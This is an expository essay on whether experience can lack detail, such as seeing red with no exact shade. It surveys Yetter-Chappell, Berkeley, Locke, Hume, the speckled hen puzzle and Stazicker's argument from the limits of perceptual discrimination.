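# Sparse Experience: Whether Minds Built Differently Could Experience Less Detail Than We Do

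## What a sparse experience would be

Sparse experience is experience that leaves open some detail that the thing experienced must have. A red ball, for example, must be some exact shade of red, even if nobody ever measures it. A sparse experience of the ball would be an experience of it as red but as no particular shade. The experience itself would contain no exact shade for the person to overlook or fail to name.

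Many philosophers have thought sparse experience impossible. In the eighteenth century, George Berkeley asked his readers to try to picture a triangle that was neither equilateral, isosceles nor scalene, confident that they could not. The philosopher Helen Yetter-Chappell argues in *Low-Res Consciousness* (2025) that human experience is already a little sparse, and that minds built differently from ours could have far sparser experiences than any human can.

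"Experience" here means phenomenal experience, the kind there is something it is like to have, such as how the ball looks to a person. A camera registers the ball's colour without having any such experience. A mind's cognitive architecture is its fixed organisation, meaning the senses it has, the ways it encodes information, and how these connect. An owl's architecture differs from a person's, but learning the names of forty reds doesn't change a person's architecture. Yetter-Chappell concedes that no amount of physiology will tell us how it feels to be a bat, but she thinks we can reason from outside about the structure of experience, in particular how much detail it contains.

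It also concerns only sensory experience, meaning perception and mental imagery. Thoughts often leave out details, and this is uncontroversial. Yetter-Chappell's example is the opening of a joke. The words "a man walks into a bar" don't specify the man's height or whether he is wearing an overcoat, but when we picture him, it seems he must be either clothed or unclothed. Nave (2021), in *Visual experience in the predictive brain is univocal, but indeterminate*, quotes John Searle drawing the same contrast for colour. Searle thinks that calling a thing brown leaves open a range of browns, but that "to see a brown colour does not in that way leave a range".

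### Determinables and determinates

The logician W. E. Johnson introduced the terms used in this dispute in 1921, in a chapter called *The Determinable*. A general property such as colour is a determinable, and a more specific way of having it, such as red, is a determinate of it. The terms are relative, so red is a determinate of colour and a determinable of scarlet, to use the example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates*. The series ends with a maximal determinate, a shade that has no more specific version. Johnson insisted that our idea of a determinable has "a distinctly positive content". Being coloured is already a way for something to be, and a different way from being shaped. This matters for sparse experience because an experience of colour without an exact shade is supposed to still be an experience of colour.

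In *The Visual Presence of Determinable Properties* (2018), James Stazicker makes the idea more exact by following Eric Funkhouser in treating a determinable as a space with dimensions. Colour has three dimensions: hue, saturation (roughly, how vivid or greyish the colour is) and brightness. An exact shade is a single point, with one value for each dimension. Scarlet is a small region, and red is a larger one that contains it. Length has one dimension, so an exact length is a point on a line and "between 5 and 10 cm" is a stretch of that line.

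Shape is more complicated, because the number of dimensions depends on the number of sides. A flat figure with straight sides needs a value for the length of each side and the size of each angle. "Triangular" sets the number of sides at three but leaves the lengths and angles open, provided they form a closed figure. "Equilateral triangle" also sets the angles and proportions, leaving only the size open, and "equilateral triangle with sides of 6 cm" sets the size as well.

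One property is then a determinate of a second when it differs from the second only along the second's own dimensions and allows some but not all of the values the second allows. Scarlet is a determinate of red because it allows only part of red's range of hue, saturation and brightness. "Red and square" is more specific than red but is not a determinate of it, because squareness is not a value of hue, saturation or brightness.

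In these terms, a sparse experience specifies a region of a property space but no point within it. Someone might experience a line as between 9.995 and 10.005 cm long, to use Stazicker's figures, without experiencing it as having any exact length. The person need not experience the bounds or the centimetres, which belong to an outsider's description of the property the person sees. Sparseness in this sense comes in degrees. Experiencing something as 4 to 8 metres long is sparser than experiencing it as 5 to 7 metres long, because the first range contains the second.

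A region is also more than a list of alternatives. The philosopher Ned Block, who doubts that determinables belong in descriptions of how things look, objects that "rectangular or triangular or circular" does not describe one way for a thing to look. Stazicker agrees, but replies that a determinable has a unity that a list of alternatives lacks. Red things all resemble one another in colour, for example, while things that are red or round need not resemble one another in any respect.

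The words "and no point inside it" carry much of the weight in the definition. Someone who sees one exact shade of red presumably also sees red, and sees a colour, a complication that *On the notion of "phenomenal precision"*, a commentary on Block, raises for any attempt to say how precise an experience is. General properties turn up in even the most detailed experience. An experience is sparse only if nothing more specific turns up with them. The principle known as Determinacy rules this out: whenever a general property is present in experience, it holds, a fully specific version of it is present too. (Stazicker, who names the principle and argues against it for shapes and sizes, states it for sight in good viewing conditions.)

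Philosophers mostly agree on something like Determinacy for balls and hens, as opposed to experiences of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the standard features of determinables the rule that an object must have a determinate of every determinable it has. It also lists possible exceptions, including one from Evan Fales, the number of speckles on an imagined or hallucinated hen. A hen in a yard has a definite number of speckles whether or not anyone can count them. Whether an imagined hen must have one too is a simple case of the dispute about sparse experience.

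### Sparse in feel or sparse in what it represents

A representation can leave out details of what it represents, which Yetter-Chappell calls representational sparseness. A map can show a mountain range as a cluster of triangles without showing how many mountains there are or how high they are, and a river as a blue line without showing its depth. Someone could imagine Colorado in the same way, picturing triangles for the Rockies. A stick figure inside a square marked "bar" can likewise represent a man of any height in any coat. Yetter-Chappell finds this kind of sparseness undeniable and uninteresting. The triangles on the map still have sides of exact lengths, and the stick figure has an exact height relative to the square and an outline with a colour. The drawing leaves open only what a reader takes it to show.

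She wants to defend sensory sparseness, meaning sparseness in how the experience itself feels. Such an experience would represent redness, in her words, "by being a red without being any specific type of red". The phrase is a little awkward, since many philosophers would deny that experiences are themselves red or triangular. Stazicker's wording avoids this dispute. He says a property is visually present when something seems to have it in such a way that a faithful description of how the experience feels must mention it. Sensory sparseness about colour then means that a faithful description must mention red but need not mention any exact shade.

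The philosopher Michael Tye takes blurred vision to be an everyday example of indeterminate experience. He describes an eye test in which the fifth row of the chart is too blurred to read. You can't tell exactly where the segments of the letters lie, so you can't tell which letters they are, and Tye concludes that your experience is indeterminate in both respects. Yetter-Chappell agrees that your interpretation of the experience leaves these details of the chart open, but she denies that the experience itself is indeterminate. She argues that a printer could reproduce the blurred row exactly and every pixel of the printout would be fully specific, so blur belongs with the map and the stick figure.

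The printer test is weaker than it seems. A printout that looks just like the blurred row is fully specific, as all printouts are. Whether the experience is also fully specific depends on whether experiences share the detail of the pictures that match them, which is close to the point in dispute. Munton, in *Visual indeterminacy and the puzzle of the speckled hen*, rejects a related assumption she calls "pictorialist", that we see general properties only by seeing more specific ones. In her view, vision routinely picks up general information without the specifics.

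Chasid (2013), in *A Case against Representationalism*, gives better support for Yetter-Chappell's reading. He accepts Tye's account of blurred experience, on which the experience places an object's edge between two limits without specifying where between them it lies. Chasid then describes a coin seen through unfocused eyes, with a hazy rim that has a texture of tiny dots. If the dots moved about within the haze, the experience would feel slightly different, but it would still place the coin's edge between the same limits and add no information about the coin. If so, the haze has specific felt features that represent nothing, and the experience feels quite definite even though it leaves the exact position of the coin's edge open. But Chasid stipulates the dots, so readers who find no such texture in their own blurred vision have little reason to change their view.

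Much of the disagreement depends on representationalism, the view that what an experience represents settles how it feels. If a representationalist like Tye is right, the haze can have no felt detail beyond what it represents, and an experience that represents the edge only roughly will also feel rough. The two kinds of sparseness would then always occur together. Tye also does not think that viewers read what an experience represents into it afterwards. Later, in *Filling In and the Nature of Visual Experience*, Tye (2020) compared visual experiences with drawn pictures and with incomplete descriptions. He found that blur gives no good reason to prefer the comparison with pictures, although he preferred it on other grounds. Fred Dretske, by contrast, held that blurred vision misrepresents a sharp-edged object as a fuzzy one. If so, blur leaves nothing unspecified. Because philosophers interpret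 blur in such different ways, it cannot serve as an agreed example of sensory sparseness, and Yetter-Chappell is wise to rest her case on other examples.

### Absence, vagueness and ignorance

Stazicker and Tye call such experiences indeterminate. Rick Grush uses the term "generic phenomenology" for experiencing something as belonging to a general kind without experiencing it as any specific member of that kind. For example, you experience a word at the edge of the page you are reading as a word, but not as the particular word it is. Yetter-Chappell avoids "indeterminate" because it suggests that something about the experience is unsettled. On her view, when an experience of red has no exact shade, it is a definite fact that the shade is missing.

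Stazicker says that a determinable property is present in the experience and no exact one is. He explicitly distinguishes this from the claim that it is vague which exact shade an experience contains, in the way that it may be vague whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Fink (2019), in *How many stripes are on the tiger in my dreams?*, makes a related point about a dream. "Bald" has borderline cases but "having 42 stripes" has none, so if a dreamed tiger has stripes but no number of them, this is not because the word is vague.

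The edges of a region can still be vague. Stazicker allows that there may be no precise fact about whether the range of lengths someone sees begins at 9.995 cm or very slightly below. But wherever the bounds are set, the person sees a range of lengths rather than a single one.

The tiger example also shows how hard sparseness will be to detect. A dreamer who is asked how many stripes the tiger had will probably be unable to answer. The dream image may have had sixty stripes, with the dreamer having no access to the number. There may have been no image, only a false memory of one. Or the image may have been of a striped tiger with no definite number of stripes. Only the third would be sparse experience, and Fink considers it the weakest of the three accounts. Since all three fit the dreamer's failure to answer, a report like "I couldn't tell you which" can't by itself establish that an experience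 was sparse.

Nave separates two things people mean by calling perception determinate: that it gives a single take on the world, and that it gives full detail. She accepts that human vision usually gives a single take but denies that the take is fully detailed. A sparse experience would likewise give a single take without full detail. The ball would look red, which is one way for a ball to look. An experience in which the ball looked as though it might be scarlet or might be crimson would not be sparse, because it would give no single take.

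### Other things that go by the name

Philosophers also ask whether some creatures, such as sea slugs, are neither definitely conscious nor definitely not. *Borderline consciousness?* (2023), a commentary on Eric Schwitzgebel's treatment of that question, notes that he is asking whether consciousness is present, and that the contents of consciousness can uncontroversially be indeterminate. The question of sparse experience is about contents, but it is controversial when it concerns how the experience feels.

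Schwitzgebel has also distinguished five ways in which consciousness might be sparse or abundant, though none is quite the one at issue here. The first is how many beings are conscious, which might be only mammals and birds or might include snails and earthworms. The second is how much of the time a conscious being has experiences. It might have them nearly always, or only now and then, with blanks during absent-minded driving. The third is how many senses it has experience in at once, from one or two to all of them. People disagree, for example, about whether a reader absorbed in a page also feels the shoes on their feet. The fourth is how much of the visual field is experienced, from a few degrees around the word being read to the rims of the reader's glasses. The fifth is how many kinds of property experience includes. Someone looking at a tree might experience only its colour and shape,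 or also its being a tree, looking ancient and inviting a climb.

A creature could be at the abundant end of all of these scales and still see red without seeing a particular shade of it. The scale for kinds of property is the closest to measuring sparseness in Yetter-Chappell's sense, but it measures how many property spaces an experience involves. Sparseness depends on how large a region the experience leaves open within one of those spaces. A pang of anxiety, for example, doesn't involve colour at all, so it would be odd to call it a sparse experience of colour.

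### Yetter-Chappell's argument in outline

Yetter-Chappell starts from experiences people already have. Colours at the edge of the visual field don't seem to be any exact colour, and the eye and brain take in and preserve little colour detail from that region. She infers that the best explanation is that these experiences are as sparse as they seem, and she makes a similar case for the angles of rapidly moving figures. People are also used to hearing a sound somewhere off to the right but at no exact place. An owl, used to locating sounds precisely, might call such an experience inconceivable, and she thinks humans make the same mistake when they say this about sights without exact places. She moves from mild to extreme sparseness using a principle she calls More of the Same, which holds that if some sparseness along a dimension is possible, nothing in principle bars more of it. She then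 argues from sparse locations to sparse shapes, including Berkeley's triangle, by supposing that experiences may be built from elements such as lines and edges rather than independent pixels. She extends the pattern to events that seem not to be simultaneous and yet seem to come in no order, which she calls the most tentative part of her case. She concludes only that such experiences are possible for some mind or other, and she admits that she can't picture the triangle any better than Berkeley could. She ends with artificial minds, which would have great potential for sparse experience, if they had experiences at all, because every parameter of their architecture can be modified.

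## The objection that such experience is incoherent

The best-known description of a sparse triangle comes from John Locke, though it did not help his case. In *Of Maxims*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), Locke argues that children know particular truths, such as that a stranger is not their mother, long before general ones, such as that a thing cannot both be and not be. He says that general ideas take "pains and skill" to form, and gives the example of the general idea of a triangle, which must be "neither equilateral, equicrural [isosceles], nor scalenon; but all and none of these at once". He adds that such an idea is "something imperfect, that cannot exist".

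Locke wanted general ideas to explain how one word can cover very different things. "Triangle" applies to figures of every proportion, and he thought the word must stand for an idea that contains what they share. But his phrase "all and none" combines two different proposals. The first is an idea of a triangle that is both equilateral and scalene, which would contain a contradiction. The second is an idea that leaves the triangle's proportions open, which on the face of it would not. Yetter-Chappell defends only the second.

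### Berkeley's challenge

Berkeley, in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), quotes Locke's description and invites readers to look for such an idea in their own thoughts. He reports that any hand or eye he imagines has to have "some particular shape and colour".

Berkeley also argues from the principle that no one can conceive separately what cannot exist separately. He accepts that he can imagine a nose apart from a face, or the upper half of a man joined to the body of a horse, because these parts could exist separately. But motion cannot exist without a speed and a path, so he thinks no one can form an idea of motion that is "neither swift nor slow, curvilinear nor rectilinear".

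Berkeley's own account of general thought uses only fully detailed ideas. A geometer showing how to cut a line in half draws a black line an inch long and uses it to stand for every line. Someone proving that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles may picture a right-angled isosceles triangle. The proof doesn't rely on the right angle or the equal sides, so it holds for all other triangles too. This is representational sparseness, since the picture has every detail and only its use is general. Berkeley also grants that someone can consider a figure "merely as triangular" without attending to its angles. So an image might seem to lack proportions only because the person is ignoring them.

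If Berkeley is right, nobody needs sparse ideas to think about triangles in general, but such ideas may still be possible. His principle also has less force against Yetter-Chappell than against Locke, because he was attacking the view that the mind abstracts by starting from particular colours it has seen and leaving out whatever distinguishes them. A mind with coarse enough senses would have nothing to leave out, because it would never have sensed the exact shade.

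Scholars also disagree about whether Locke meant images at all. Michael Ayers holds that Locke's ideas are mental images, in which case Berkeley's test is fair. Connolly, in *Berkeley and Locke*, argues that Berkeley restricted ideas to perceptual content, while Locke counted any unit of mental content as an idea, including what we would now call concepts. Locke does say that small children's ideas of their nurse and mother are like pictures. But his evidence for general ideas is what people can do. An adult can say almost at once that an animal is a dog, and Locke infers that the adult has some standard to compare it with. This inference doesn't require the adult to find a picture of a generic dog in their mind.

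Connolly adds that Berkeley needs something similar. If the idea of Fido is to stand for all others "of the same sort", the thinker must already be able to group Fido with Lassie and leave out a banana. On Connolly's reading, Berkeley attacked a theory of images, but Locke's theory included concepts. This may answer the objection to Locke, but it doesn't help Yetter-Chappell, because she defends the possibility of the image, though for minds unlike ours.

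### Hume's three arguments

Hume tried to prove Berkeley right in *Of abstract ideas*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He also used habit to supply the sorting ability that Connolly finds missing in Berkeley. When we hear the word "triangle", we may picture an equilateral one. If someone then claims that all triangles have three equal angles, the scalene and isosceles ones "immediately crowd in upon us" and we see that the claim is false. The picture is general, despite being exact, because we are ready to call up others.

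Hume gives three arguments that every idea must be exact in this way. One is that we can separate things in thought only if they are different things. The precise length of a line is not a different thing from the line, so we can't think of the line without its precise length. Like Berkeley's principle, this is an argument against subtraction. Hume strengthens it in a footnote by saying that blue and green resemble each other more than blue and scarlet do, although they have no common ingredient. If so, redness is not a part of scarlet that would remain if the rest were removed. A defender of sparse experience can agree with all of this, because a determinable, as Stazicker describes it, is a region in a space of properties, and a region is not an ingredient of the points inside it.

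Another of Hume's arguments starts from "impressions", his name for sensations and other vivid experiences. He says that every impression has definite degrees of quantity and quality, and that an impression without them would be "a contradiction in terms". He concludes that "ideas", the fainter copies of impressions that we have in thought, must have them too. When an impression seems confused, he attributes the confusion to its "faintness and unsteadiness".

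"This is red" and "this is no exact shade of red" contradict each other only if whatever is red must be some exact shade, which is the point in dispute. Hume's doctrine that ideas copy impressions doesn't settle it either, since if some impressions lacked exact shades, the ideas copied from them could lack them too. His remark about faintness and unsteadiness supports the objection better. An experience might seem to have no exact shade because it is faint, or because it flickers between several exact shades too quickly for anyone to settle on one. Anyone who claims to have found a sparse experience has to rule out both possibilities.

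In his remaining argument, Hume says philosophers generally agree that "every thing in nature is individual" and that a real triangle with no precise proportions is absurd. He argues that nobody can clearly conceive what is absurd, so nobody can have an idea of such a triangle. But picturing a triangle without picturing its proportions is different from picturing it as having none. Similarly, a witness who says that the thief wore a hat, without mentioning its colour, is not saying that the hat had no colour.

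Hume answers that the idea in the mind is also a thing in nature, so it must be as individual as anything else, whatever we use it to represent. But this helps him only if an idea of a triangle is itself triangular. The witness's sentence is also an individual thing, with an exact length and loudness, yet it has no exact hat colour because it has no hat colour at all.

### The argument in steps

Hume's theory of impressions contains a simpler argument, which Stazicker draws out of it. Applied to red, it goes like this:

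1. When someone has an experience of red, something red is present to their mind.
2. Whatever is red is some exact shade of red.
3. The person experiences whatever colour the thing present to their mind has.
4. So the person experiences an exact shade of red.

The conclusion is Determinacy, applied to colour. Step 3 is necessary because someone could be aware of a thing that has an exact shade without experiencing the shade. It is easy to overlook because the first two steps seem sufficient.

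Sense-datum theorists accept all three premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sense-Data* describes sense-data as supposed mental objects that we are directly in contact with in perception and that have exactly the properties they appear to have. On this theory, someone who looks at a tomato forms an image that is itself red and round. That image is the red thing step 1 requires. Step 3 also follows, because a sense-datum can't have a colour it doesn't appear to have.

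Many philosophers now think instead that experiences have representational content, meaning they represent the world as being a certain way. These philosophers can reject step 1. Someone who hallucinates a red rat need not have anything red in their mind, just as the word "red" need not be written in red ink. The experience could represent the rat as red without representing it as scarlet or crimson. But rejecting step 1 only removes a reason for believing in Determinacy. Every visual experience might still represent an exact shade.

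Others hold that perception relates us directly to objects, with no inner image or representation in between. They take the red thing in step 1 to be the tomato itself. It has an exact shade, as step 2 requires, but they can reject step 3 because the tomato has many properties that a person looking at it doesn't experience. This reply works well for objects we see, but less well for mental images. Someone picturing a triangle with no particular proportions has no triangle in front of them to supply the missing details, so defenders of this view need a separate account of imagery to determine whether such a picture is possible.

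Stazicker notes that few philosophers today would give Hume's argument, yet Determinacy still tempts them. He suspects this is because we still treat experiences as inner objects. We rightly assume that the thing we see has some exact shape, but then we take it to be something in the mind and so think that its whole character must be apparent to us. Determinacy is also tempting because objects do look like objects with exact properties. Timothy Williamson says that a black circle on white paper looks perfectly circular to him, and perfect circularity is an exact shape. Stazicker replies that the black circle may only look the way a perfect circle looks. A drooping tree may similarly look the way a sad person looks, but we don't conclude from this that the tree appears to be sad.

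Stazicker and Hume also measure exactness differently. Stazicker measures it in physical quantities, so an exact length is exact to any number of decimal places. Hume measured it by the smallest qualities anyone can experience. By Hume's measure, a mosaic with large tiles is as exact as one with small tiles, since every tile has its own definite colour, and a creature with very coarse vision could have experiences that fully met his requirement. Stazicker thinks Determinacy fails by Hume's measure too, because the finest properties we experience in some conditions are less specific than those we experience in others. A follower of Hume could answer that the tiles are simply larger in some conditions. "Low-res" may be a slightly misleading name for what Yetter-Chappell has in mind, because a low-resolution picture has fewer details but its pixels still have exact colours.

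### The speckled hen

Sense-datum theorists needed all three premises, and the problem of the speckled hen made these hard to defend together. Gilbert Ryle put the problem to A. J. Ayer, who discussed it in *The Foundations of Empirical Knowledge* (1940), and Roderick Chisholm wrote an article about it in 1942. Suppose you glance at a hen with 47 speckles on the side facing you. You can see that it has many speckles, but you couldn't say how many. According to Ayer, you are directly aware of a speckled sense-datum, which raises the question of how many speckles the sense-datum has.

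If the sense-datum has 47 speckles, it has a property it doesn't appear to you to have, but sense-data are supposed to have only the properties they appear to have. If it has no definite number, it has many speckles, but not 46, 47 or any other number of them. Ayer chose the second answer. Chisholm, writing during the Second World War, compared this answer to predicting that victory would come in 1943 but in none of its twelve months.

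Chisholm did not think the speckles simply pass unnoticed. Futility Closet's *Certainty* (2024), a blog post on his article, quotes him as saying "we are unable to make a reliable judgment about what we do notice". This was a serious problem for philosophers who hoped to base all our knowledge of the world on judgments about our own experience, because they needed those judgments to be infallible.

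If every speckle appears separately in your experience, the experience contains a definite number of speckles, even if you haven't counted them, because any collection of separate things has a number. Chisholm's comparison fits this case, since a year contains nothing besides its months. But you might experience the hen's side as speckled without experiencing each speckle, just as you can experience a lawn as grassy without experiencing each blade. Your experience would then leave the number of speckles open.

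Fred Dretske and Michael Tye disagreed about this. Nanay (2009) concludes that the puzzle has no universal solution, because sometimes, as Tye held, we don't see each of the speckles, and sometimes Dretske's account is correct. That seems sensible, since a hen with four speckles at arm's length probably doesn't produce the same kind of experience as a hen with four hundred across a farmyard.

Ernest Sosa argued that the number is always definite. He set out rows of dots, with two in the top row and one more in each row below, up to ten. Each row looks as though it has one more dot than the row above, and the top rows plainly look as though they have two dots, then three. So the bottom row, he reasoned, must also look as though it has a definite number. But lower down, a row may simply look a little longer than the one above it, and you can see this without seeing whether it has nine dots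 or ten.

Munton traces the puzzle to the "pictorialist" assumption, which she rejects. If we can see that a hen has many speckles before we see anything more exact, as she thinks, the hen is no problem for sparse experience. Even if she is wrong, the hen is a poor test of sparse colour, because the number of speckles is fixed once all of them are present, while an experience of red has no collection of parts that would fix its shade in the same way.

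### Is a determinable just a list?

Ned Block objects to determinables in experience on the grounds that "rectangular or triangular or circular" does not describe one way for something to look. The same worry applies to colour. To be red is to be scarlet, crimson or one of the other reds, so something that looked red but no particular shade would seem to have to look scarlet-or-crimson-or-some-other-red, and nothing looks like that.

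Stazicker replies that two descriptions can apply to exactly the same things without being equally good descriptions of an experience. "Square" and "square or a round square" apply to the same things, because there are no round squares, but nobody would use the longer phrase to say how a tile looks. So the fact that "red" and the list of reds cover the same things doesn't show that an experience of red is an experience of the list. In his doctoral dissertation, *Attention and the Indeterminacy of Visual Experience*, Stazicker also uses the unity of determinables to explain how an experience of a determinable can feel like the experience of a single colour or shape.

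It's less clear how far this unity extends. Yetter-Chappell imagines an experience that leaves hue open across orange, red and purple. These are neighbours on the colour circle, so they form an unbroken range and Stazicker's reply applies. An experience of "red or green, but nothing in between" would be only a list, so Block's objection would fully apply. An experience of something as coloured, with every hue left open, is harder to judge. The range is unbroken, but crimson and pale green have so little in common that it's difficult to say what the single look would be. Stazicker's reply therefore supports mild sparseness more than extreme sparseness.

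### Red without a shade

Stazicker's position is compatible with every red thing being an exact shade of red. The line on the page has an exact length, but you see its length only as falling within a range. Yetter-Chappell makes the stronger claim that an experience can itself be a red, or a triangle, of no specific type.

Someone who thinks that experiences are themselves red can't use the easiest replies to the argument. Someone who thinks that experiences merely represent red can reply that there is no red thing in the mind, but she can't, because on her account the experience is red. She also can't say that the experience has an exact shade the person doesn't experience, because she is talking about how the experience feels, and its felt qualities are the ones the person experiences. She has to reject step 2 and hold that something can be red without being any exact shade of red.

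She can also be read more mildly. "Red", when applied to an experience, might name a kind of feel rather than the kind of colour that tomatoes have. A sparse experience of red could then have an exact feel that isn't the feel of any exact shade. Hissing sounds offer a rough model. "Sss" sounds higher than "shh", but neither is a note on a piano. Each is a definite sound in a high or low region of pitch, without having an exact pitch within that region, and nobody thinks this is incoherent. If experiences of red can be like this, every experience has an exact feel, and there are more exact feels than exact shades.

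This reading fits Yetter-Chappell's view that the shade is definitely missing, and it avoids Hume's contradiction. It also makes her thesis less startling, since the sparse experience would itself be another specific type of experience. It would count as a red because it resembled experiences of scarlet and crimson more than experiences of blue. She probably intends a stronger claim. "If this sounds wild, you've understood it right!" she writes of experiences that are red but no specific red, and she is now working on a book arguing that reality, as well as experience, can be radically sparse.

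The metaphysician Jessica Wilson thinks something can have a determinable without a determinate, and in 2013 she based an account of indeterminacy in the world on this idea. According to Wilson, a thing is indeterminate in some respect when it has a determinable property but doesn't have exactly one determinate of it at some level of detail. It may have more than one, as when an iridescent feather is red from one angle and blue from another, and neither is more truly its colour than the other. It may also have none. Wilson and others have applied the account to quantum mechanics, where, on some interpretations, a particle can have a quantity such as position or spin without having any exact value of it.

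If we take Yetter-Chappell literally, a sparse experience would be a thing with no determinate, in Wilson's sense. Wilson calls this indeterminacy and Yetter-Chappell avoids the word, but they differ mostly in terminology, because Wilson also thinks it is a settled fact that the exact value is missing. Elizabeth Barnes and Robert Williams's rival account would suit Yetter-Chappell much less well. They hold that every way the world might be is fully precise, and that there is indeterminacy when it is unsettled which of these ways is actual. On their account, an experience of red would always have an exact shade, though it might be unsettled which shade it has.

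David Glick, a critic of Wilson's account, argued in 2017 that when a quantum particle has no exact value of a quantity, we should say that it lacks the quantity altogether, including the determinable. A sceptic could similarly grant that an experience can lack an exact shade, but claim that no colour is then present either, only a judgment that the thing has some colour. Logic can't settle this dispute, because it depends on whether things that look no particular colour ever still look coloured, rather than just strike us as probably coloured.

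Other philosophers think that having a determinable consists in having one of its determinates. On this view, a tomato's redness is just its being the exact shade of red that it is, so without that shade, nothing would make it red. Wilson disagrees, and thinks that some determinables may be basic features of the world. But the objection is more convincing for tomatoes than for experiences. A tomato is red because of the exact way its skin reflects light. It is much less certain what makes an experience an experience of red. It might be a brain process that responds to reds in general and does not vary with the shade. Such a process would still be individual, as Hume thought everything in nature must be, because particular cells would fire at exact rates, but none of this detail would amount to an exact shade of red.

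## The argument from the limits of what we can tell apart

Stazicker thinks human vision is sparse about lengths and shapes even in the best conditions, with good light and the object straight ahead. He starts from a row of lines, each very slightly longer than the one before. No two neighbours look different in length, but the last line plainly looks longer than the first.

This is hard to explain if every line looks to have some exact length. You can see that the first and last lines differ, so they must look to have different lengths. The apparent length must change somewhere in the row, so at least one pair of neighbours must also look to have different lengths, but neighbours don't look different. If two lines can look to have different lengths without looking different, it's unclear how the way a line looks could explain what you judge about it.

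### Overlapping ranges

Stazicker's solution is that each line looks to have a length within some range, and no exact length inside that range. Suppose the row has four lines:

| Line | Length it looks to have | Lengths shared with the next line |
|---|---|---|
| First | 9.995 to 10.005 cm | 10.002 to 10.005 cm |
| Second | 10.002 to 10.012 cm | 10.009 to 10.012 cm |
| Third | 10.009 to 10.019 cm | 10.015 to 10.019 cm |
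| Fourth | 10.015 to 10.025 cm | |

He proposes that we judge two lines to differ in length when their ranges have no length in common. The first and second lines could both be 10.004 cm long, so nothing in your experience rules out their being equal, and you notice no difference. No length falls within both the first range and the fourth, so those two lines look different. (In a row this short, the first line would also look different from the third, and the second from the fourth. With smaller steps, you would have to go further along the row before you saw a difference.)

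The puzzle disappears because overlap, unlike equality, isn't transitive. If the first line equals the second and the second equals the third, the first must equal the third. But the first range can overlap the second, and the second can overlap the third, even when the first and third don't overlap. Stazicker proposes that lines typically look different when their ranges don't overlap, and that we judge by how the lines look rather than by consciously comparing ranges.

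Some philosophers have suggested instead that how long a line looks depends on which line you compare it to. The second line might look 9 cm long beside the first and 10 cm long beside the third. But its real length doesn't change, so at least one of these experiences must be an illusion, and such illusions would be common even in ideal conditions. Ranges avoid this problem, because a line of exactly 10 cm could look 8 to 11 cm long at one moment and 9 to 12 cm at the next, and both experiences would be correct. But once we accept ranges, we can explain the row without supposing that the way a line looks changes at all.

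As Stazicker accepts, the row alone doesn't refute Determinacy. Each line might look to have an exact length, and two lines might look different only when their apparent lengths differ by more than a certain margin. This coherently explains the same judgments, so he needs a further reason to prefer ranges.

### Vision doesn't respond to exact lengths

Stazicker's further reason concerns what the visual system is sensitive to. He calls a visual response sensitive to a property if the response, when it occurs in the normal way, would not have occurred without that property. Suppose you see a line exactly 10 cm long, from a distance where your eyes can't pick up differences smaller than about 0.01 cm. If the line had been a millionth of a centimetre longer, your visual system would have responded in the same way, so the response is not sensitive to the line's being exactly 10 cm long. It is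 sensitive to the line's being between 9.995 and 10.005 cm, because a line outside that range would normally have produced a different response. All eyes have some limit of this kind, so the point applies to every shape and size we see.

Stazicker also assumes that experience normally presents things as they are, and that it does so because the properties it presents make a difference to our visual responses. Since ranges of length make such a difference and exact lengths don't, we have a reason to think that experience presents ranges of length, but no similar reason to think that it also presents exact lengths.

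Stazicker considers a reply based on J. L. Austin's example "France is hexagonal". On one reading, the sentence attributes an exact shape to France, and we count it as true because France is close enough to that shape for the purpose. Visual experience might likewise present a line as exactly 10 cm long and count as accurate when the line is near enough to 10 cm. Stazicker answers that "hexagonal" gets its exact meaning from other uses, such as proofs in geometry, where it matters whether a figure is strictly a hexagon. Vision has no equivalent, he argues, because nothing in visual experience, or in its effects on what we believe and do, depends on whether a line is exactly 10 cm long.

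I would be surprised by a successful reply on behalf of exact lengths as part of what vision tells us about the world.

Someone who separates how an experience feels from what it represents, as Chasid does, could accept the whole argument and still hold that the line has an exact felt length, but they would need other evidence for that. The sparseness in Stazicker's example is also very slight. The range is 0.01 cm, a tenth of a millimetre, whereas an experience of a triangle with no particular proportions would leave out far more detail.

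### How wide the ranges could be

Stazicker's rule requires lines that look different to have ranges that don't overlap, so the ranges must be narrow for us to see such small differences. But he allows for exceptions in which the ranges do overlap. Most of the second line's range still lies above the first line's, so someone might guess with better than even odds that the second line is longer.

Jeremy Goodman pressed a more general version of this point against Ned Block, who agrees with him in *The Puzzle of Perceptual Precision* (2015). Suppose you experience one pattern as having a contrast between 4% and 98%, and another as having a contrast between 4.1% and 98.1%. Each range covers almost every possible contrast, but the two experiences differ, so in principle you could use them to tell the patterns apart.

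Sometimes we can detect a difference that neither experience contains on its own. Two guitar strings tuned very slightly apart may sound the same when you pluck them one at a time. When you pluck them together, the sound waves interfere and the volume pulses, which reveals the difference. Block also points out that people with absolute pitch can name perhaps a hundred pitches but can tell thousands apart. In an experiment by Mazviita Chirimuuta and David Tolhurst, people classified patches by contrast, and their performance fell sharply once there were more than four grades.

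So good discrimination is compatible with very sparse experience. It is equally compatible with exact experience that we label poorly, and the results on pitch and contrast may reflect only this poor labeling.

### The price: inexact introspection

The first two lines in the row have different ranges, but you can't notice this, however carefully you attend to your experience. If Stazicker is right, we can't learn exactly which properties we experience through introspection.

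Christopher Peacocke based an objection on this point in 1989. His example was the direction in which you see something. Suppose you can't tell direction a from direction b, or b from c, but you can tell a from c. Peacocke assumed that two experienced directions are the same if and only if they seem the same. Then a is the same as b, and b is the same as c, so a is the same as c. But a and c seem different, so by the same assumption they are not the same. He concluded that there are no precise experienced directions, and he meant this to rule out ranges with exact bounds too. He preferred to describe an experience by its "matching profile", the range of properties that the experience does not enable you to distinguish from what you see.

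Stazicker rejects Peacocke's assumption that experienced properties are the same whenever they seem the same. He accepts that if you see one line clearly and another in poor light, you may well notice that you see the second less precisely, even if neither looks longer. In his terms, the range of lengths has widened, for example from 5–7 metres to 4–8 metres. But he thinks you can't notice a small shift in the range, such as from 4–8 metres to 6–10 metres, unless the objects themselves look different in length.

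These differences have effects even though we can't introspect them, so they are less suspiciously convenient than they may sound. With the ranges in the table, you can tell the first line from the third but not the second from the third. Your experiences of the first and second lines therefore let you make different judgments, even though you can't tell the two experiences apart.

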